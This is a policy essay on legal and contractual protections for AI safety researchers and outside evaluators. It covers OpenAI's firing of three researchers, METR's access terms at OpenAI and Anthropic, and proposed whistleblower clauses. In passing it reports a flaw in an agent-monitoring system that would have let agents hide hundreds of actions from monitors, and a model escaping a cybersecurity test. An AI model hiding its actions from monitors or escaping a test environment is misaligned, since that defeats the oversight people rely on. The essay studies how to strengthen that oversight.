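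On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a *Wall Street Journal* article reprinted by Hindustan Times, gives the fullest account of what followed. Security staff questioned the three researchers and asked them to unlock their personal phones. They found that some had set the messaging app Signal to delete their conversations with Greenblatt. According to Balesni, the investigators suspected Greenblatt of the leak. A week later OpenAI dismissed the three in simultaneous meetings.

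OpenAI said in a public statement on 9 October that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" (reprinted in Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*). It said the breach of trust went beyond what the researchers had described, and denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns. The company told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once, and not only in their work with an outside evaluator (KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). A spokeswoman told the *Journal* that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

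The researchers each describe a different explanation. Korbak said OpenAI told him, without details and never in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote, as quoted in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). Balesni said the company accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property. Wang said OpenAI's reason was that she had opened an executive's email. She had once needed access to the inbox for recruiting and had asked the company to remove it. When she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she reported it herself. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself, which leaves its objection unexplained.

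All three deny sharing confidential information, and Greenblatt denies being The Information's source. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that he believes OpenAI fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its models.

OpenAI has not disclosed what information the three mishandled, who received it or which rules they broke. It said it generally keeps employment matters private. It might also struggle to describe a leak without confirming the secret, just as officials could not explain what James Doyle had revealed. METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

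Some evidence supports OpenAI. All three had expressed alarm in public without losing their jobs. Korbak had written that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and glad that he was allowed to say so, according to thezvi. A company tracing a real leak would also have reason to ask about deleted messages. But OpenAI had assigned Korbak to work with METR, and it has not identified any secret that any of the three disclosed. Many people in technology companies also use disappearing messages as a routine precaution. Without the investigation's findings, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI punished a breach or used one as a pretext.

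OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024. He said the company objected to his sending a document to outside researchers for comment, although he had removed anything sensitive. He thought the real cause was a memo he had sent to the board about weak security. thezvi noted in *OpenAI #8* that this was only Aschenbrenner's side, and that OpenAI had not replied more than a week after he gave his account.

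Evidence of the effect on colleagues comes mostly from the three people OpenAI dismissed. Korbak told the *Journal* that former colleagues were now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outside organisations. In an open letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees, the three said that communications about the dismissals had left staff "afraid to speak", according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. Serving employees made almost no public comment, perhaps because they were afraid, agreed with the company or did not know the facts.

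The three asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. The company says it agrees with their recommendations, which also include keeping outside evaluators inside OpenAI and preserving the ability to monitor models. Clear rules would help even if OpenAI's account is entirely true, because a researcher who cannot tell whether a permitted conversation might later count as a breach has good reason to avoid it.

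### Outside evaluators as the new advisers

METR and similar organisations now do for AI developers much of what confidential panels did for presidents. They read files the public cannot see and in return accept limits on what they publish. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but companies give it access to their models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. The companies choose who evaluates them, and an evaluator that lost its access would have little to report, a problem JASON also faced with its sponsors.

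The terms of outside testing and investigation changed several times during 2026. In June, METR (2026) published a test of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. In the Hugging Face investigation, two METR researchers and Greenblatt spent six days on OpenAI's premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) opens with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to the conclusions.

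METR accepted tighter terms for a pilot project at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. One researcher from METR and one from Redwood examined OpenAI's agent-monitoring system, using company devices that never left the premises. They found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the evaluators had agreed to publish only a broad summary, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI could redact that summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had cut. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its live systems, but the evaluators had not checked the repairs.

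METR's October review of an Anthropic risk report shows how an evaluator can give the public useful information without revealing secrets. Anthropic had published its August report with some material removed. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) used the internal version to examine Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned goals.

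Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. They had less confidence in the company's safeguards, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also told readers that the public version left out examples that had affected their judgement. Those examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

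Readers of the METR review cannot check the withheld examples, but they know that the examples exist and that the public version gives too favourable an impression. The government advisers who kept silent under the old bargain could not have published even that, and neither could the hypothetical researcher with her classified test.

Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. According to Jurkovic and colleagues, the company redacted nothing, and the reviewers adjusted some wording after its comments but changed none of their conclusions. They had access only to the internal report, so they could not check whether it had omitted anything. They had agreed to these terms before Anthropic promised evaluators broader access.

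Anthropic announced the terms of METR's access on 15 October. Earlier that week Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Under the final agreement, six METR employees received company computers, office space and access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models remain off limits. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can object to them in public without revealing the redacted material.

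Other evaluators have weaker rights. Anthropic is creating three levels of access, and evaluators at the lowest level need its approval to publish. They include SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. A bad finding about those weapons may be the hardest to publish safely, but it is also the one the public would most want an independent body to be able to announce.

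In November METR published a longer study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, under an agreement that predated the October terms. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could tell readers whether its findings depended on the redactions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR added that some of the findings that "most informed our conclusions about risk were redacted".

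Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the company had "redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that explaining exactly what had sped up the research would help rivals go faster and so increase the risks that worried METR. This is the strongest argument for secrecy in AI, and it resembles the physicists' reason for withholding their uranium and graphite results in 1940. But Anthropic had an interest in METR's conclusion, since METR was judging whether the company had crossed a line it had set for itself. Anthropic was also preparing to sell its shares to the public.

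Ajeya Cotra works at METR but was writing for herself in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. An auditor can certify a company's accounts in private because accountants agree on the rules. When experts do not yet know how to measure a risk, other researchers need to see the evidence and argue about it, or the public must rely on a few people's opinions. In 1974, Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel made much the same case for opening up government advice.

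American law has begun to formally recognize outside evaluation of AI, but it does not yet require the kind of openness that Congress imposed on federal advisory panels in 1972. In September 2026, California passed a law creating a system to certify independent AI evaluators. That month, the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump that commits participating companies to using external auditors and having an independent committee review the findings.

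### Laws written for AI staff

The contractor statutes protect AI company employees only when they report problems connected with federal money or contracts. California, New York and the European Union have gone further, and Congress is considering a bill.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers companies that train the largest models. It protects employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation of SB 53 or a "specific and substantial danger" to the public resulting from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than a billion dollars of damage. Employees can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or managers and colleagues with power to act. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous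 internal channel and send monthly updates on the company's response to anyone who uses it.

SB 53 forbids any company rule or contract, including a confidentiality agreement, that prevents these reports. But it does not cover contractors, most engineers outside safety work, or disclosures to journalists. It also does not protect reports to outside evaluators, so the researchers whom OpenAI dismissed could not rely on it to protect their conversations with METR. If they could show that warnings to managers about a catastrophic danger had contributed to their dismissal, OpenAI would face the same burden of proof as a federal agency accused of reprisal.

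New York's law on frontier models, the RAISE Act, takes effect in January 2027. It requires developers to publish safety plans and report incidents but has no section on whistleblowers, so staff there depend on the state's general employment law, which is broader than most. That law protects employees, former employees and independent contractors from reprisal if they tell a supervisor or a public body about a breach of law or a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. The danger need not threaten a minimum number of deaths, but they must usually try to notify the employer first. Unlike SB 53, the law does not ban agreements that discourage reporting.

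Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's general rules on whistleblowers have applied to breaches of its AI Act. They protect employees, contractors, job applicants and people who work for a company's suppliers. Someone who reports a breach does not violate a confidentiality agreement if they reasonably believed the disclosure was necessary, and no contract can remove this protection. The rules also protect people who go public if authorities failed to act on an earlier report or there is an imminent danger to the public interest. They cover only breaches of law, but the AI Act requires the makers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, so neglecting an obvious danger may be a breach. Google DeepMind's staff in London are outside the EU and depend on British law.

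### The bill in Congress

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors of AI companies, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). The bill would protect reports of security failures that might let foreigners steal AI technology, breaches of federal law, and a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. Workers could not waive these rights, and companies could not force disputes into private arbitration.

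Sayidali and colleagues give the example of an employee who foresaw that a model could escape from a cybersecurity test, as OpenAI's did in July, and warned a government body. They say it is unclear whether current law would protect this employee, but that the bill would protect people who warn of such a danger. The bill probably would protect the employee if they could name the weakness in the test environment and explain how a model might use it. An employee with only a general fear about future models would face the same difficulty as federal staff.

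In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that a single senator can stop. Lau and colleagues report that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month, and Grassley's was probably one of them. The bill was still pending on 5 November. In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, had introduced nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes.

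In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of a separate House package that would, for three years, override state rules on how companies build AI models. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that, according to Trahan's office, federal rules would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. The draft includes its own whistleblower protections. If the override extended to SB 53's protections for employees, California staff would depend on whichever federal protections Congress kept.

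None of these laws permits an employee to disclose classified information to someone without a clearance. SB 53 excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, so a lawful military deployment would probably not qualify, however dangerous. The EU's rules leave national laws on classified information in place, and the AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military or national security purposes. Grassley's bill would restrain AI companies, but the agency could still enforce the researcher's secrecy agreement and would still control her clearance. If the danger were grave enough, she could take evidence of a fault in a commercial chatbot to California's attorney general, but she could not take the result of a classified test.

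## Writing disclosure protections into contracts with AI developers

The law lets the hypothetical researcher tell few people about her classified test. A contract can name the people who must hear a classified concern, set a deadline for their reply, and bar her employer from punishing her for lawful criticism. It cannot authorize her to tell a newspaper, because an agreement between two parties cannot suspend the criminal law on secrets. American agencies and their contractors have used some of these clauses for years, with mixed results.

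### Clauses that already exist

American agencies buy most goods and services under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR). FAR clause 52.203-19, *Prohibition on Requiring Certain Internal Confidentiality Agreements or Statements* (2017), bars contractors from making their staff or subcontractors sign or obey a confidentiality agreement that stops them "from lawfully reporting waste, fraud, or abuse" on a government contract to a federal investigator, such as an inspector general. Contractors must tell current staff that older restrictions of this kind no longer apply, and must include the clause in their subcontracts. The government may not pay a contractor that it finds in breach.

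The clause does not mention dangers to the public and, as National Law Review points out, does not cover reports to Congress, although the contractor reprisal statutes cover both. It exempts the government's own secrecy agreements and any other agreement that staff sign because an agency asked them to. Enforcement is light because bidders declare their own compliance, and under the *FAR Overhaul*, a rewrite of the purchasing rules that agencies began adopting in 2025, officials may rely on that declaration unless they have reason to question it.

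The rewrite kept the clause's number, but the number may change. In June 2026 the government proposed moving every clause to a new series beginning with 52.4, according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026).

The clause may not bind AI developers. The Pentagon's 2025 deals with them were "other transaction" agreements, so the clause would apply only if the parties wrote it in. Congress also defines these agreements as something other than ordinary contracts or grants, and a company could therefore argue that the reprisal statute does not apply either. Copying the statute's terms into the agreement would remove that doubt.

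The Justice Department has two savings clauses for the confidentiality agreements it requires. The terms of its *General Non-Disclosure Agreement* (2016) "do not supersede, conflict with, or otherwise alter" the rights that the savings clause in Standard Form 312 also preserves. The clause in its *Intelligence Related Non-Disclosure Agreement* (2016) is much narrower, preserving only disclosures to Congress or an authorised official that are "essential to reporting a substantial violation of law". A researcher who found that a lawful intelligence tool did not work could not rely on that clause.

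Officials often forget these clauses. The inspector general's *Review of the Department of Justice's Nondisclosure Policies, Forms, and Agreements* (2025) examined 89 confidentiality documents for the department's own staff. Only three contained the full savings clause that Congress requires, and 19 had an outdated version. The inspectors attributed this to ignorance of the rule and confusion over which documents it covered, and did not think anyone had left the words out on purpose. Officials corrected 14 documents during the review.

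Contractors' staff were no better protected, according to *Notification of Concerns Regarding the Department of Justice's Compliance with Laws* by Horowitz (2021), then the department's inspector general. The federal firearms bureau had left the notice of whistleblower rights out of two contracts worth about $29 million, and then found the same omission in 74 others. One contract with the Marshals Service forbade staff to speak to officials outside their chain of command without permission. After an employee of a prison contractor reported a problem to a federal official, the contractor punished the employee by forbidding contact with such officials for six months. The department had once required contractors to confirm that they had told staff about their rights, but it decided to drop that requirement because no statute demanded it and checking many contracts might be impractical.

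Signers keep their rights even when an agreement omits the savings clause. The Department of Justice's *Whistleblower Protection and Non-Disclosure Policies, Forms, or Agreements* tells staff to read the clause as if it were part of whatever they signed, but someone who has never heard of the clause will not know to do that.

Nuclear contractors work under stronger terms. The Code of Federal Regulations' *DOE Contractor Employee Protection Program* (2019), known as Part 708, protects contractors' staff at Energy Department sites who report dangers to the department, Congress or their employer. Staff may also refuse work if they reasonably fear it will seriously injure someone, including a member of the public. They must first ask the employer to remove the danger and must report their refusal within 30 days. Part 708 does not protect anyone who improperly discloses classified information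 while making a report.

James Doyle's first complaint under Part 708 failed, and other employees have found the process difficult. GAO's *Department of Energy* (2016), based partly on 87 case files, found the process hard to use without a lawyer. Officials dismissed one complaint as too vague, then rejected a more detailed version on appeal because they thought it recast the events. A January 2017 rule change clarified that the Department of Energy can fine contractors for retaliation over nuclear safety.

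Part 708 cases are also slow. Micheal Ramirez filed a complaint against Triad, the company that now runs Los Alamos, in May 2025, and the DOE Office of Hearings and Appeals issued *In the Matter of Micheal Daniel Ramirez* (2026) in August 2026. The general reprisal statute sets shorter deadlines, but agencies do not always meet them. An agency head has 30 days to act on an inspector general's report, but the Office's *In the Matter of Stephen Christopher* (2026) is dated 72 days after the report in that case.

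Nuclear workers, including those at commercial power plants, can instead use 42 U.S.C. 5851. They have 180 days to complain to the Labor Department, and can sue in federal court if the department has not made a final decision within a year. Since GAO's review, the Energy Department's enforcement office has checked these complaints every quarter to identify contractors it should penalise.

Rules against reprisal protect people who raise concerns but do not require anyone to answer them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's procedure for differing professional opinions does require an answer. Under that procedure, a panel reviewed Michael Peck's concern and he received a published reply, though not the reactor shutdown he wanted. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) proposes a similar dissent channel for a hypothetical government project to build AI that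 matches human abilities. The channel would have to resolve each concern, not just record it, and a surrogate would argue the case so that the dissenter could stay anonymous.

Universities have the most experience with publication clauses. They commonly give a sponsor 30 to 60 days to review a paper before publication, so that it can remove its own confidential data or apply for a patent, but they do not let it veto the results. Betty Dong, a pharmacist at the University of California, San Francisco, signed a contract to study thyroid medicines that required the written consent of her sponsor, a drug company, to publish. She found that cheaper rivals worked as well as the company's product. In 1995 the company invoked the clause, and she withdrew her paper from a leading medical journal shortly before it was due to appear. The journal published it two years later, after the dispute had reached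 the press.

### Four agreements and eight clauses

The people who build and test a military AI model work under four kinds of agreement: between the government and the developer, the developer and its employee, the developer and an outside evaluator, and the government and the individual who signs a secrecy agreement. Who can enforce or waive a promise depends largely on which agreement contains it. A researcher employed by the developer is not a party to its contract with the government, and courts rarely let outsiders enforce such contracts. If the Pentagon requires the developer to respect her right to speak, she cannot easily sue over a violation unless her employment contract repeats that promise. Her employer also cannot relax her secrecy agreement, because she made it with the government.

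The clauses below would cover most of the gaps.

| Clause | Agreement it belongs in | Nearest existing model |
|---|---|---|
| Staff may report to named recipients, including Congress, without telling the company | Government and developer, repeated for employees | Contractor reprisal statutes |
| A cleared recipient accepts secret concerns and answers in writing by a deadline | Government and developer | Differing professional opinions |
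| Reviewers have 30 days, after which authors may publish unclassified text | Government and developer; government and individual | University research contracts |
| Staff may criticise any project using public facts | Developer and employee | Anthropic's promise on non-disparagement |
| Staff may decline classified work | Developer and employee | Part 708's right to refuse dangerous work |
| The company may not stop sponsoring a clearance because of a report or lawful criticism | Developer and employee, with a matching promise from the government | The ban on agencies withdrawing clearances as a reprisal |
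| Evaluators may publish, and may reveal that the company cut passages | Developer and evaluator | METR's October 2026 terms with Anthropic |
| Contractors pass the clauses down, tell staff about them and pay if they break them | All except the secrecy agreement | FAR 52.203-19 |

### Reporting a secret concern

Listing who may receive a disclosure is of little use if researchers cannot lawfully reach those people. The inspector general's hotline may be an unsecured phone line, and the official who answers may have no clearance for the programme. The researcher would also have to decide whether that official had a need to know. The government could make that decision in advance by writing a contract that names cleared people in the inspector general's office and on the staff of the relevant congressional committees, states that they need to know about safety failures in the programme, and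 provides a secure way to reach them. Researchers could then use that channel without breaking any rule. This is probably the most useful of the eight clauses, because only the government can provide it and it reveals nothing to the public.

The recipients also need to understand what they are told. Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, a guide for legislators, recommend that agencies receiving reports about AI have technical experts available. They cite as a model the European Union's deadlines of seven days to acknowledge a report and three months to respond to its substance. Three months is too long if an agency is about to use the system. The government has moved urgent warnings much faster. Hastings-Woodhouse describes a channel for critical intelligence, set up in 1959, that in its first year cut the time for a warning to reach the White House from nine and a half hours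 to less than one.

Defenders of confidential advice will object that this clause damages candour. Engineers who expect a committee to read their test reports may write blander ones, as American diplomats did after senators had attacked their colleagues' reports from China. This risk is greatest with Congress, whose members may use a bad test result against an opponent. The contract cannot require staff to try the technical panel first, because they cannot sign away their statutory right to report to Congress, but it can make the panel faster and more expert than the alternatives. Secrecy did not make the government better informed at Livermore, where Roy Woodruff's managers would not send his corrections to officials.

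Executive Order 14438 complicates reports to Congress because it requires contractors to tell the White House about congressional requests. National Law Review notes that the order does not address employees, who generally need no permission to make a protected report, and that it is unclear whether the order covers committee staff who contact an individual. The contract could state that an employee's own report is not a request to the company, so the company has nothing to pass on, but the White House could still read the order differently. An official might also order the company to act against an employee who makes a report, and no court has decided whether the reprisal statutes' exception for mandatory orders would cover an instruction under the executive order.

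### Publishing and criticising

The Pentagon's standard clause on unclassified information lets a contracting officer withhold approval to publish indefinitely and without giving a reason. A better clause would let the researcher request approval herself, give the officer 30 days to reply, and require any refusal to identify the passage at issue and the harm it would cause. If the officer did not reply in time, she could publish.

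If a contract released every manuscript once the review deadline passed, an author could publish a secret before anyone had decided whether the text was classified, and no contract could make that lawful. Release by default therefore has to be limited to text that a classification reviewer has already passed, or that an author without access to the classified programme has written. For a cleared author whose manuscript is still waiting, a missed deadline should trigger something else, such as an automatic appeal to a senior official who has ten days to respond. That is slower than release by default, but much faster than the eleven months that Melvin Goodman waited.

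The government should also promise individual authors that it will not punish them for relying on its written approval, a promise that would have protected Doyle.

The right to criticise a company using public facts should be written mainly into the employment contract, because a private employer can usually dismiss a critic. Ganz and Koch advise American legislators not to protect disclosures made to the public, because such protection would be unprecedented in the United States. A company can still make promises to its staff without a precedent. LawAI, a group that studies law and AI, explains in *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* that American courts usually let adults sign away rights they would otherwise have, which is how OpenAI could ask departing staff never to criticise it. The same freedom of contract allows a company to promise that staff may criticise it, in their own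 names and without permission, as long as they reveal no secrets.

The promise should also protect employees' equity. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported median pay of about $557,000 a year for Anthropic's engineers, of which 44 to 57 percent is equity. An employee who expects to lose about half of that income for publishing an article has a strong reason not to write it.

Readers, including an enemy, may treat a cleared employee's opinion as a hint about what the secret files contain. The clause can reduce this risk by forbidding the author to confirm or deny anything about classified work, but it cannot remove it. Silence would not remove it either, because a well-informed critic who suddenly stops writing also reveals something. Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin published their case against missile defence while both had access to secret programmes, and the Pentagon cleared it.

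### Declining classified work and keeping a job

Engineers who have never seen a classified test of a model can discuss its weaknesses more freely than those who have. Theodore Postol refused to read a secret document for this reason. Staff of AI developers should be able to decline access to classified material, both when they are hired and when a project changes, without losing pay or equity. Part 708 is only a partial model for this protection, since it covers employees who refuse dangerous or unlawful work but not those who decline access to remain free to speak.

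A clause that lets engineers decline classified work protects their conscience and freedom to speak better than it protects the quality of the project. Its main weakness is that someone else will usually do the work. If the engineers with the most doubts decline, the classified team may also end up with fewer people inclined to object. A developer could reduce that risk by asking the remaining staff to review each other's tests, but it cannot force doubters to join.

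People who accept classified work depend on the company's sponsorship, which is its statement to the government that they need access. When Los Alamos stopped sponsoring Doyle, he had nothing to appeal. The employment contract could require the company to give its reasons in writing, and to offer other work at the same pay, if it ended an employee's sponsorship within a year of the employee's report or critical article. The government could promise in its own contract not to ask for anyone's removal because of such a report.

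The agency can still withdraw a scientist's clearance, and since the Supreme Court's decision in *Egan*, judges rarely examine whether its reasons were sound. Internal appeals are not dependable either. FEDagent's *DOJ Not Handling Whistleblower Cases Involving Cleared Personnel Properly* reports that the Justice Department lacked the legally required appeal process for staff who alleged retaliation and whose clearances it had suspended for more than a year. The contract therefore cannot preserve her access, but it can protect her salary if she loses it.

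### What outside evaluators may publish

METR's October 2026 agreement with Anthropic, which permits narrow redactions and lets METR object in public, is the best starting point for evaluators. A standard clause should extend those terms to every evaluator, set a deadline for the company's review, and require the published report to state whether the redactions affected its conclusions. Ganz and Koch also propose legal protection against retaliation for evaluators, since whistleblower laws often cover only employees.

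AI developers have a serious objection about trade secrets. LawAI warns that if a law protected every disclosure, a company could obtain a rival's model weights by hiring one of its employees. It also warns that publishing details of a dangerous capability could help people reproduce it. These are good reasons to keep methods out of public reports, but not to hide a conclusion, such as that a safeguard failed in testing, or the fact that the company removed something from the report.

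A company also has more freedom to allow disclosure of its own secrets than of the government's. Federal law already gives immunity for confidential reports of lawbreaking, and the company can go further by promising not to sue over confidential reports of dangers that break no law. It could agree that a named official will receive the evaluator's full report. In either case, a rival would get the secrets only if the official leaked them.

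Even under a contract that protects disclosure well, a developer might never invite back an evaluator that published a harsh report. Multi-year contracts would help, as would a clause that prevents the developer from ending one early because of a finding. If a government hires the evaluator to run a classified test, the secrecy agreement governs the results and the developer cannot authorise their release. The government would have to agree to publish a general finding itself.

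### Enforcement and what the government can undo

The Justice Department's record suggests that notifying employees and checking compliance matter as much as good drafting. Developers should give each employee the clauses in writing and confirm to the contracting officer that they have done so. They should also include the clauses in their contracts with subcontractors, cloud providers and evaluators. Old contracts need attention too. The DOE Office of Inspector General (2019) suggested adding the standard whistleblower clause to contracts with two companies, but only if the department made major changes to those contracts.

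The penalty in the FAR clause is a cut-off of funds, which is so drastic that officials are unlikely to use it against a company whose model they rely on. A fixed payment to the employee is a more credible penalty. Ganz and Koch suggest that the law presume retaliation if an employer dismisses or demotes someone within 90 days of a report, as a California statute does. The parties could adopt the same rule by contract.

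Secrecy can still stop a researcher from enforcing a contractual disclosure protection. The company may say it had a good reason for its actions but cannot reveal it, and the government may tell the court that a trial would expose state secrets. A state secrets claim ended Nira Schwartz's suit over missile tests. Secrecy can also affect disputes between the parties to a defence contract. In *General Dynamics Corp. v. United States* (2011), which concerned a cancelled stealth aircraft, the Supreme Court held that when secrets prevent a court from judging an apparently valid defence, the court should leave each side with what it already has.

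A contract can protect employees who file reports by making payment depend on facts that are not secret. A judge can establish that an employee filed a report on one date and lost her sponsorship on another without learning what she reported. If the contract entitles her to a year's pay whatever the company's reason, the court does not need to examine any secrets. Some people would file weak reports to protect themselves from a dismissal they saw coming. To guard against this, a cleared arbitrator could hear the company's evidence of misconduct in private, if the employee agreed to arbitration after the dispute arose and not as a condition of being hired.

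The government can end most contracts at any time and pay only for the work done, and its officials can propose new terms. National Law Review expects agencies to carry out Executive Order 14438 partly through contract changes, and advises companies to check whether the new wording requires more than the order does. A later statute could override any of the eight clauses. The government's own promises are therefore the least secure. The developer's promises to its staff and evaluators survive the end of a government contract, unless the Pentagon requires the developer to drop them to get the next one.

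Developers may refuse to raise these clauses with the Pentagon after seeing what it did to Anthropic. But Anthropic was trying to limit how the military used its product, while these clauses leave every decision about use with the government. The Pentagon would give up only some control over who hears about failures. Developers can also adopt the employment clauses without asking the Pentagon, and they compete for researchers who care about such protections. Congress could do more by requiring the clauses in every agreement to buy AI models, including "other transaction" agreements.

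### The researcher's case, day by day

Suppose the researcher works under today's typical terms, and her agency plans to start using the model on day 30. On day 1 her classified test shows that the model fails at its task. On day 2 she tells her manager, who replies on day 5 that the customer knows about some limitations. She cannot check this, because she has no official need to know what the customer has seen. It takes her until day 15 to find a cleared person in the inspector general's office and a secure room to meet in. The office takes her report and gives no date for a reply. On day 30 the agency starts using the model.

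On day 40 she gives her company a draft article arguing from published research that models of this kind are unreliable. Nobody answers, and she publishes it on day 70. Two days later the company moves her to other work and ends her sponsorship, which it calls routine. She files a reprisal complaint on day 80. If she gets no decision, she can sue on day 290. By then the agency has used the model for 260 days. The company will argue that it acted because of the article, which the reprisal statute does not protect, rather than her report, which the statute does protect.

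Now suppose all four agreements contain the new clauses. On day 2 she sends the result over the classified network to the technical panel and the inspector general's named contact. Because the agency is about to use the model, the panel has 14 days to reply. On day 16 it confirms the failure and recommends a delay, but the programme's managers decide to go ahead with a human checking each output, and give their reasons in writing. She thinks the checks are too weak, so on day 17 she takes the result and the managers' reasons to a cleared member of a congressional committee's staff, without asking anyone's permission.

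The committee can question the Pentagon before day 30 and threaten the programme's funding. It may also decide that the managers are right. She submits her article on day 20, and by day 50 the reviewers have cut one paragraph and approved the rest. She publishes it the next day with a note that the government removed a passage, much as Victor Marchetti's publisher left blank spaces in his book. Meanwhile, an outside evaluator with the right to publish might report that the commercial version of the model makes similar mistakes, which would give the public some evidence from a source that never saw the classified test.

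On day 53 the agency withdraws her clearance, citing a security concern it will not describe, and she has no realistic way to overturn the decision. Her employer must keep her on unclassified work with the same pay and equity, and she can still write from public facts. If her customer had been an intelligence agency, the reprisal statute would not have covered her report, and her employer's promises would have been almost her only protection.

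The agency may still use the model, and readers of her article do not know that it failed. The panel could tell her how the model did in later tests while she had a clearance, but after day 53 it cannot. She has to rely on the people she informed to keep asking.
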